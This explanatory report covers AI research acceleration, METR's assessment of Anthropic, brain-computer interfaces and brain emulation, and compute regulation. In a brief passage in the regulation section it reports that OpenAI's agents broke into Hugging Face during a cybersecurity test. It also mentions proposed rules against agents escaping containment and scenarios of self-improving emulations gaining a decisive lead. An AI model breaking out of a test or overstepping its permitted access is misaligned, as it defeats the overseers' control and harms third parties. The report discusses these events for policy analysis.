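Eth and Davidson based their estimates of r largely on work by Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, the middle estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning the best use of limited resources) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas. They raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because these studies miss some kinds of improvement, such as new abilities.

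However, researchers had more computing power every year during the periods these studies cover. If that extra power produced some of the gains, the studies overstate what the researchers contributed. Researchers may also have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale, which they couldn't do if the scale stopped growing. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their estimate to between 0.5 and 2. They present the second concern as a possibility, but it is more serious because Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains they could explain came from methods that help more at larger scale.

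Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of compute. With better methods, each experiment needs less compute, so a lab can run more of them on the same chips. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Small experiments can also help predict how large models will behave. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Barnett's catalogue gives this argument some support, because a lab with 100,000 H100s could run 12,500 experiments at once on eight chips each.

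Automating all AI research does not guarantee an explosion in progress. Cunningham and colleagues define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI systems being able to keep speeding up progress even if human labor, training compute and other outside inputs do not grow. Whether this happens depends on how strongly progress responds to each input.

As a rough test, the figures for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues cite imply that methods improve by a factor of about 2^0.95 each time the combined input of labor and experiments doubles. If better methods reduce the computing needed for AI researchers and for experiments by the same factor, both inputs grow together on the same chips, and r is 0.95. If each experiment instead takes as many operations as before, only labor grows. Labor has a weight of 0.67, so r is 0.67 × 0.95 ≈ 0.64.

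Both values are below 1, so progress would gradually slow down. But 0.95 is so close to 1 that a small error could reverse the conclusion, and the figures come from one company. The calculation also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. If AI researchers can't easily replace experiments, r will fall further as the number of researchers grows.

Training time could also hold back an explosion, since each new generation of models now takes months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that labs could use some of the gains from better methods to shorten training. If efficiency improves 30-fold, a lab could train a model in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective compute into it. If the first run took 60 days and each later run took half as long as the one before it, all the runs together would take no more than 120 days. This works only if efficiency improves enough between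 runs to allow both shorter training and a better model.

The compute bottleneck is therefore a better argument against an unlimited explosion than against a fast start. Even with r at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in less than a year. Eth and Davidson compare this to the total yearly progress of recent AI, including gains from new hardware. If a government froze hardware just as AIs took over the research, it could still face a year of progress at about that pace, with AIs far more capable than those of 2025.

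### What METR found at Anthropic

In 2026, AI was already speeding up research at one leading company. METR examined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from August 12 to October 29, conducting about 15 staff interviews and reviewing internal data on test scores, compute and unreleased models. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

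The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's previously published figure of 1.7 didn't include its newest unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

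This was faster than many people expected. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a 20% chance that progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave it 8%. Those forecasts were about growth in "effective compute", which counts better methods as extra hardware, so the threefold acceleration isn't directly comparable with METR's doubling.

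METR thinks AI's help caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but it calls this number very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI looked at AI progress more generally and found that models that reason before they answer had improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of its four measures. But developers had also begun to use more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer in the same few months, so here too it is hard to tell which change mattered.

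METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute wasn't growing faster than before, which largely rules out larger training runs as the cause of the acceleration. More experiments could still be a cause. Tadepalli argues that once AI had made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments too. He estimates that this would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

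Greenblatt's formula shows how this could happen. If labor and compute for experiments both double, research goes twice as fast. Doubling labor alone makes it only 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast, less than half of the gain. However, Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives to buy more compute, which don't show how much the company bought. If he is right, government restrictions on compute for experiments could slow AI research more than METR's 80% suggests.

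It is also unclear how much more productive the researchers became. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Kwa (2026) used the amount of code instead. Kwa is a METR researcher but was giving a personal opinion, which some colleagues dispute. Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that if the code was as good and as concise as before, AI coding tools alone had more than doubled what each researcher could do.

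Very different combinations of these numbers could double Anthropic's research speed. Under Greenblatt's formula, with no extra compute for experiments, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive for research to go twice as fast. If they were 12 times as productive, research would go almost four times as fast, which is more than METR thinks likely. But if researchers and compute are hard to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a 12-fold gain in productivity would make research almost exactly twice as fast.

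These explanations imply different futures. If researchers are 3.5 times as productive and Greenblatt's formula is right, better AI helpers will keep speeding up the research. If they are already 12 times as productive and compute is hard to replace, Anthropic is close to the ceiling of 2.2, and to go much faster it will need more compute for experiments.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of experiment compute, training compute, data or new methods would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is some evidence that progress isn't close to a limit, but METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information and isn't confident in its conclusion.

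Outsiders can't check how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He defended the deletions in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying that explaining the speedup could show other developers how to go faster.

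## What cheap computing would do for brain-computer interfaces and brain emulation

AI researchers can do most of their experiments on computers, but brain researchers also need surgery, tissue samples and living volunteers. Cheap computing would therefore speed up some parts of their work much more than others, both in brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or send signals to it, and in brain emulation, which would use a detailed computer model to reproduce what a particular brain does.

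### Building and testing an interface

To bring an interface to patients, a company has to design electrodes, have surgeons implant them, record and decode brain signals, and convince regulators that the device is safe and useful.

The electrodes limit how much there is to decode. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs. Utah-style arrays push rows of tiny needles into the brain, close enough to detect individual neurons firing. Neuralink uses flexible threads, and Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film on the brain's surface. Synchron's device sits inside a blood vessel, which makes the operation easier but the signal weaker and less precise.

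Faster computers can help engineers design an electrode, but surgeons still have to implant it and wait to find out how well it works after five years in someone's head. If regulators want two years of safety data, the trial takes at least two years, and running ten trials at once wouldn't shorten it.

Decoding is the step that uses the most computing. Much of the recent progress has been with people who have lost clear speech to a stroke or to ALS, a disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. The person tries to speak, and software turns the brain activity into text or a synthetic voice. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) lists results for one user with ALS. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, the system got 9.8% of words wrong after about two hours of training data. Later it averaged 2.5% when the user copied sentences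 and 3.7% in conversation. Another system, with a 1,024-word vocabulary, produced speech at 47.5 words a minute with a delay of about a second.

Researchers also compete on shared recordings, which makes it easier to tell better software from better electrodes. According to *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), one group of models reached a word error rate of 5.68% on such a test, and a later group, first trained on recordings from other tasks and species, reached 5.10%. Zhang et al. (2026), in *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, used the same approach to build a single network that converts brain signals directly to text. It reduced the error rate for this kind of decoder from 24.69% to 10.22%.

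These decoders take very little computing to train. *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (2026) trained its decoders in two stages on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card made for video games. Each stage took less than two hours. Further training made the results worse, because the model started to memorize its examples instead of learning general patterns. Even at 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, four hours on that card would come to about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. A language model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train uses over 30 million times as many.

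### Recordings are scarcer than chips

More data improves decoding where more training doesn't. For *Scaling Law in Neural Data* (2024), researchers recorded 175 hours of one person's brain activity through the scalp. When they used only about 10 hours, a typical amount, the decoder identified the correct piece of speech 2.5% of the time, far less often than with the full set. Faster computers would not shorten the time needed to record that data. In *Shared latent representations of speech production for cross-patient speech decoding* (2026), Spalding, Duraivel and colleagues identify the need for so much data from each patient as an obstacle to wider use of implants.

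Researchers can partly get around this by combining recordings from many people. This is difficult because surgeons place electrodes differently and no two brains are alike. Khajehnejad and colleagues note that a decoder that works well for one person can work poorly for another. However, *BrainWhisperer* (2026) found that training a decoder on several datasets improved its performance on each of them.

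Tang, Spalding and Cogan (2026), in *Pretraining for Sample-Efficient Neural Interfaces*, used unlabeled recordings, in which nobody had matched the brain signals to a task. Hospitals collect many of these while monitoring patients who have electrodes in their brains. Tang and colleagues hid 75% of each recording and trained a network to fill in the missing parts. They also gave the network each electrode's brain region and the arrangement of the electrodes. Without that information, the training made performance worse.

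With 164 labelled examples from one person, their model interpreted other people's signals as well as a simpler method did with 3,500, about 21 times as many. But accuracy was still low. The tasks were yes-or-no questions about what people saw and heard while watching films. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect decoder scores 1, the simpler method scored 0.587 with the full set of labels and the new one scored 0.608.

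Decoding also gets harder as signals change from day to day. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that works without a separate language model to correct its guesses. It got 23.8% of characters wrong. Its performance varied mainly with signal quality from session to session, and more computing can't recover a signal that the electrodes didn't pick up.

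The main bottleneck for interfaces is therefore the supply of good recordings, which depends on implants, operations and patients' time. A lab that got 100 times as many chips today would still have the same few patients. Cheap computing does help indirectly. *BrainWhisperer* uses a speech recognition model that OpenAI had already trained on ordinary audio, so interface researchers get some of the benefit of large training runs without paying for them. If thousands of people had implants that recorded all day, compute for training decoders could become scarce too.

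### Mapping a brain

A brain emulation would have to produce a person's answers by the same internal processes as the brain, not just imitate them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. To build an emulation, developers would need to scan the brain, trace its wiring, work out what each part does, and run the resulting model.

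Cheap computing would do little to reduce the time or money needed to image a human brain in enough detail to show its synapses, the connections between neurons. To see synapses, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo whose author made rough estimates with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude, estimates that imaging a human brain this way would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. A newer method swells the tissue so that light microscopes can see the same details. With faster equipment, it might take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion. A project with enough microscopes could finish in a year, but preparing the tissue would take several weeks even with unlimited money.

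Cheap computing would help far more with tracing the wiring. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human corrections. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, better AI has since cut the cost of corrections to about that of imaging. The full cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 for recent work on zebrafish. Cheap storage would help too, since the raw images of a human brain would fill more than two billion terabytes before compression.

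In June 2026, researchers published the first complete map of a fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. That fly was female, and in September *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male with 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It has more neurons than any other brain map so far, and people still needed years to check and label it.

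| | Neurons | Wiring map | Best simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete since 1986 | Crawls realistically but can't learn |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | Single circuits, such as eye control |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | Complete for both sexes | Predicts activity in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | Detailed pieces of cortex |
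| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimeter, mostly unchecked | Simplified neurons at 1/120 of real speed |

### Working out what each part does

The worm shows how little a wiring map explains. Researchers have had a map of its 300 neurons for 40 years, and any laptop can simulate 300 simple model neurons, yet nobody has a faithful emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons in the worm's head one by one and measured the response in others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the routes the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that spread beyond their synapses.

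No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain. A newly released dataset combines brain activity and wiring from the same fish, which should make it easier to learn how the two relate. For mammals, researchers will probably have to infer most of what neurons do from their structure, because they can't record from a whole living brain in such detail.

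Learning is harder still to model. An emulation that can't change its synapses might behave sensibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories. To learn the rules for how synapses change, scientists could grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, and then preserve them to see how their synapses had changed. The 2026 memo estimates that each measurement would cost $30–100 and that the project might need a million to 100 million measurements, or more. The neurons take one to three months to mature, and each gives only one result because the measurement destroys it.

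Very cheap computing could let simulations replace some of these experiments, which is probably how it would help emulation most. Simulating the molecules in a synapse for long enough to see it change would currently cost $20,000 to $2 million. If computing became 3,500 times cheaper, matching the gain in energy efficiency that Drexler's nanocomputers might bring, the cost would fall to about $6–570. A simulation also records every step instead of just the end result, so each one could provide as much information as 10 to 100 experiments. Scientists would still have to measure how the molecules behave and test the finished rules on real animals.

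The memo's author expects a human emulation to take at least six months, and probably more than a year, even with superintelligent AI, because researchers would have to find the rules, test them on a mouse and scan a human brain, mostly in that order. Without superintelligent AI it will take much longer, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests a few decades.

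### Running the model

A simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which a single modern AI chip can deliver. But it also needs one to two terabytes of memory, four to seven times as much as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip has. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that for emulating mammal brains, memory and the connections between chips are now bigger hardware problems than processing speed.

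*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that emulating one human brain at normal speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, mainly to hold the state of its 170 trillion synapses. Renting 20,000 chips, the paper's middle estimate, would cost about $40,000 an hour, compared with perhaps $200 for a skilled human worker. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 could have run about 900 emulations. Delays in moving data between chips would limit each emulation to about five times human speed.

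### Sandberg's simulation

Before most of these results, Sandberg (2014) tried to estimate which obstacle would be overcome last. His *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* generated 100,000 random futures. Each future had random values for how detailed an emulation has to be, the project budget (between $1 million and $1 billion), and the future path of computer prices. The start of serious research and the time needed for scanning and neuroscience also varied at random. Emulation arrived once the hardware, the scanning and the neuroscience were all ready.

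Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of the simulated futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Half of the futures that produced an emulation did so by 2064. Sandberg acknowledged that these figures come largely from his own guesses about how hard each step would be.

If hardware is the last requirement for brain emulation to be met, a project's whole budget buys one emulation, so a million dollars buys between 0.001 and 1 emulation. If neuroscience comes last, the result is a running overhang like the one Shulman and Sandberg described for AI, which grows the longer the neuroscience takes.

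Suppose $10 million buys enough hardware for one brain emulation, but the neuroscience takes another 30 years. If price-performance rises by 49% a year, it will grow about 160,000-fold in that time, and $1 million will then buy enough hardware for 16,000 emulations. They could arrive with little warning. If hardware were the limit, people would see emulated mice and monkeys first, but a breakthrough in neuroscience could come after decades of little apparent progress.

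The most common outcomes in the simulation were below 1,000 emulations per million dollars, but in the top quarter of simulated futures the number reached several billion. Those extremes aren't believable as forecasts, because Sandberg's model left out the cost of electricity. In his middle projection, a dollar of hardware in 2100 performs about 8 × 10²⁶ instructions per second. Even at the efficiency of Drexler's nanocomputers, that hardware would draw almost 80 gigawatts, several times what all the world's AI chips used at the start of 2026.

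The choice of historical data also matters, mostly because it changes how often hardware never becomes good enough. This happened in 20% of all futures with the main dataset and 51% with an older one from Nordhaus. Among the futures in which emulation happened, hardware came last in 32% with Nordhaus's data, neuroscience in 51% and scanning in 17%. If the futures in which hardware never became good enough also count as limited by hardware, its share is about 65% with the main dataset and 67% with Nordhaus's, so hardware was the obstacle about equally often.

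Recent estimates make a neuroscience delay look more likely than it did in 2014. At $26,000 each, 20,000 H100s cost $520 million, which is already within Sandberg's range of budgets. If the memo's estimate is right, a rich enough project could buy the hardware today but wouldn't know what to run on it. After 20 more years of 49% annual growth, the same money would pay for about 2,900 emulations. The number could be much lower, because emulations need a lot of memory, and memory got more expensive in 2026.

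### Emulations before and after nanocomputers

Yudkowsky's 2008 story about nanocomputers, which he said he didn't really believe, shows why the order of inventions matters. Several countries are racing to emulate researchers, and one succeeds a day before the others. Its emulations are healthy enough to work on improving themselves, while its rivals' emulations still have seizures and memory faults.

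Yudkowsky supposed that if molecular manufacturing already exists, the first emulations might run at 10,000 times human speed. In an hour they would have more than a year to think, and might find a way to run ten times faster. The next hour would give them over ten years, enough to reach a million times human speed and start making themselves smarter. If emulation comes before nanocomputers, the first emulations might run at a hundredth of human speed. A day's lead would then give them 14 minutes of thought instead of 27 years.

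The higher speeds would strain even Drexler's machines. The 2026 memo assumes that an emulation updates every neuron 10,000 times per second of brain time. At 10,000 times human speed, each update would have to finish in 10 billionths of a second, enough time for one of Drexler's benchmark computers to carry out about ten instructions. Many computers would have to share the work of updating each neuron. At a million times human speed, there wouldn't be time for a single instruction, so the emulations would need a much simpler model of the brain or a faster kind of computer.

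Emulations that think fast would also have to wait for slow experiments. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether they could get results from a particle collider any sooner. Improving their own software would require less waiting, which is why Yudkowsky's story starts there. He also recognized that countries might share their improvements, and then no country would get far ahead.

### Interfaces don't speed up thought

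Nanocomputers could make a brain-computer interface's decoder smaller and faster, but the user's neurons would still fire at the same rate. Yudkowsky therefore expected the order of inventions to matter much less for interfaces. A small group of users thinking at human speed would have to make themselves smarter very quickly to gain a decisive lead. He found it believable that they could, but suspected that Hanson wouldn't believe it.

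An interface can make an enormous difference to someone who can't speak, but for a healthy researcher who spends a tenth of the day typing, making typing instantaneous would raise output by only about 11%. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) examines the words people say silently to themselves, which future devices might read without the user trying to speak. That would make communication easier, but users would still have to think of the words.

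An interface could bring larger gains if it let people use AI as an extension of their own memory and reasoning. But most of the extra ability would then come from the AI, and a person with a keyboard and screen could already use much of it. Cheap computing therefore seems unlikely to produce a sudden jump in what interface users can do, unless researchers also learn how to improve the brain.

### Whether brain research leads to brain-like AI

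*Superintelligence 27* explains Bostrom's worry that people trying to emulate brains might instead build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. Developers of such an AI could stop once it was useful, long before it had a person's memories or values. They might also understand it poorly. Plentiful hardware would add to the danger because they could run a crude or inefficient version at a large scale.

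Bostrom thought emulations might be safer than AI, since they could inherit human values and might cause a slower takeoff. But people might still build advanced AI later and face a second dangerous transition, so he wasn't sure that the total risk would be lower.

The 2026 memo's author thinks brain research has little effect on AI. They count only two of 20 major ideas in the history of neural networks as clearly coming from neuroscience: the neural network itself in 1958, and a type of image recognition network in 1989. The author guesses that neuroscience now contributes about 3% of AI progress, and that spending $100 million on brain emulation would make advanced AI arrive about a day sooner.

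An average like this could leave out a rare but important discovery. Suppose there is a 20% chance per decade that brain research reveals something fundamental that AI is missing, and that the discovery would save five years. The expected gain is then one year per decade, or 10%, which is more than three times the author's main guess. The author considers those odds generous. They would be more realistic if current AI methods stopped improving, which hasn't happened.

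So far, ideas and tools have mostly gone from AI to brain research. Neural networks trace the brain's wiring in microscope images, and speech recognition models help decode attempted speech. If AI keeps advancing at its current pace, very capable systems will probably exist before anyone understands the brain well enough to copy it, and those systems may work out how to do so.

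## When regulators would restrict computing or AI research

Governments already restrict who can buy advanced AI chips, but they have done much less to limit what their own companies do with those chips. A restriction is most likely when people have seen AI cause harm, or expect it to, and when the economic loss looks bearable. To work, the restriction has to cover something that inspectors can find and measure. Rival countries must also accept the same limits or be too far behind to take the lead quickly, and the benefits of the restriction must outweigh the burden of checking that everyone complies.

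### Visible and expected harm

An accident gives lawmakers a specific problem to solve. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The next month, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a major AI bill to include rules on containing models. Such rules would make it harder for agents to escape from a test, but they would have little effect on any overhang because they wouldn't limit chips or training.

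Arguments for broader limits usually depend on harm that hasn't happened yet. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He was worried about losing control of AI systems, people using them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and permanently ban "superintelligent" AI (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

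Scher and colleagues, who wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a worldwide halt. They warn against waiting for proof of danger. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so inspectors would have many more places to watch. But voters and politicians are most willing to accept strict limits after a disaster, when those limits may no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet.

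### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments that want to influence AI development tend to start with chips. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to supply them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model. Regulators can also count chips and calculate their computing power. Finally, a handful of companies dominate the main steps of production, including chip design, manufacturing and lithography machines.

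Governments could use these features to keep an international register of AI chips and require cloud companies to report large training runs. They could also have manufacturers limit how many chips can be connected, or require several parties to approve a risky run. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which measures would be desirable, but they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone to protect privacy.

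Chip controls miss some dangers. A specialized model may be dangerous even if it uses little compute, and better methods gradually reduce how much compute a general model needs. Strict controls also encourage smuggling and give other countries a reason to build their own supply chains, which would make later controls less effective.

A quota on chip production would be the most direct way to slow the growth of compute, but governments would find it very hard to adopt. The companies best placed to enforce it would lose the most sales, and the countries where they operate would lose jobs, tax revenue and influence. If one country with advanced factories refused to join, it would win the orders that the others turned away. Governments have instead been paying for new factories and data centers. A quota would also be a poor way to stop the largest training runs, which use only a few percent of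 the world's AI compute. Other customers would have to pay more or go without, and nobody can measure precisely how much the quota would reduce risk.

### What each kind of restriction leaves behind

The overhang depends on what keeps growing during a restriction and whether anyone can use it. Suppose installed compute grows 2.5-fold a year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. After three years, installed compute is about 16 times as large and methods are 27 times as efficient.

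| What governments limit | What is waiting after three years |
| --- | --- |
| Size of training runs | Up to 16 times the chips and methods 27 times as efficient, for a combined jump of about 420-fold |
| Chip production | Very little, because developers use better methods as they find them |
| Access to chips | Chips that the excluded companies could buy or rent from others |
| Research on new methods | Ideas that nobody has pursued, and more chips for testing them |

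A limit on training runs leaves the largest overhang because it stops developers from using improvements that others keep making. The 420-fold figure is an upper bound, because chip sales might fall if companies couldn't train larger models, and researchers would find it harder to discover methods that work best at large scale.

If governments banned large training runs and stopped all research, only the 16-fold increase in compute would remain. If they limited training and chip production but not research, the 27-fold gain from methods would remain. Limiting all three would, in theory, leave almost no surge, but it would cost the most and need the most inspectors.

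When regulators lift a limit on chip production, supply grows slowly because companies have to expand factories first. Lifting a limit on access can help customers much sooner. If the chips are already running in another country, a newly permitted customer can rent them within days.

### Europe's compute threshold

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has extra duties: notifying the European Commission, testing the model, reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft.

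The threshold doesn't forbid larger training runs, so it creates no training overhang. It was politically easier to adopt than a cap because companies can keep building larger models if they accept the extra duties. It also doesn't require Europe's rivals to agree, since the duties apply to any developer that offers its model in the EU.

A fixed number of operations becomes a worse measure of ability every year. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need only about 10²⁴ in two years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold or add individual models to the list, but it must first notice that those models are dangerous.

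### The US rule on renting chips

The US government has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to keep companies from using foreign data centers to get around these limits (BIS, 2026).

Under the rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that gives restricted companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Restricted companies are those with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Like Epoch AI's measure, total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, but it counts in trillions. An H100 scores 15,832, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's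 *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a rounded figure of 750.

At 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s would take about 20 days to train a model with 10²⁴ operations and over five years to train one with 10²⁶. The limit therefore allows mid-sized projects but rules out training a leading model.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data center or to several that share their work. As written, the rule seems to allow a company to rent smaller amounts of computing in many unconnected data centers. That would be a poor way to train one huge model, which requires fast connections between chips, but the company could run many copies of a finished model. The rule would then do more to prevent the use of a training overhang than of a running overhang.

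The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data center may need new permission if it starts providing computing power to restricted companies. Centers that were already doing so have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

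This kind of restriction doesn't need China's agreement, because the United States and its allies control much of the supply, but it does need a secure legal basis. BIS previously said that its export rules didn't cover renting out computing power, since the customer doesn't receive a chip, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to expand its authority. A company challenging the rule in court could argue that BIS itself had thought it needed a new law.

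Commercial pressure can weaken access limits too. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. After industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the system. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it. In January 2026, BIS had also made it easier to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Officials now consider each application separately if the seller meets certain conditions, instead of normally refusing it.

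These changes make it hard to predict how long access limits will last. The limits give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips and get more out of the ones they have. If the United States then lifted the limits, these companies could apply their more efficient methods to much more hardware.

### Amodei's proposed speed limits

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for laws that would slow the leading developers without stopping them. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

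Amodei's proposal would have regulators block the training or use of a model that passes certain levels of ability unless its safety has improved enough to match. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers this to a cap on compute and would let a qualified agency choose the levels. The proposal would also bar a company from using a much more capable model to develop its successors during an initial period of 60 to 90 days, except for safety work.

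One such 90-day wait would leave only a small overhang. If installed compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by about 25% in 90 days. A lab that quadruples its compute each year would have about 40% more, which would make its research about 19% faster when the wait ended, assuming a research elasticity of one half. Companies would pause after each major advance instead of saving up several years of progress, so people would still see the intermediate models.

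A model's abilities matter more to regulators than the number of operations used to train it. But a developer knows how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and can fully test the model only after at least part of the training. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so they prefer a low limit on compute. A law could use a compute threshold to identify the runs that regulators should watch, and tests of ability to decide which of those runs should stop.

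Tests work only if companies can't easily manipulate them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports outside audits but worries that companies could meet the formal requirements without becoming much safer. Giving outside evaluators access might help, but Mowshowitz notes that companies have already withheld some of the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

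Restricting domestic companies can also raise the risk of catastrophe if a rival keeps racing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan compares several rules in a hypothetical race. One sets a ceiling on risk, and another, much like Amodei's waiting period, requires researchers to use months-old AI models. Without a rival, the ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the delay lowers it to 68%. With a foreign rival six months behind and developing at full speed, the ceiling raises the worldwide probability from 80% to 97%, and the delay raises it to 87%.

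This happens because both rules slow the leader mainly when AI is already very capable and dangerous, which gives the rival time to build something equally dangerous. A 12-month pause at the beginning, with the leader's research compute moved to safety, lowers the worldwide probability to 29%. All these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes the takeoff. If both countries finish, the probability after such a pause is 94%.

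Amodei wants to combine his rules with export controls and limits on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers. In Gan's model, the follower initially needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months, but halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9. Protecting methods from theft may therefore delay the rival more than slowing the growth of its hardware. It is also harder, because border inspectors can't check for ideas as they can for hardware.

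### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose much stricter limits. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

The ban would cover training runs smaller than those used for some models that anyone can already download. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because methods will have improved by the time governments sign an agreement.

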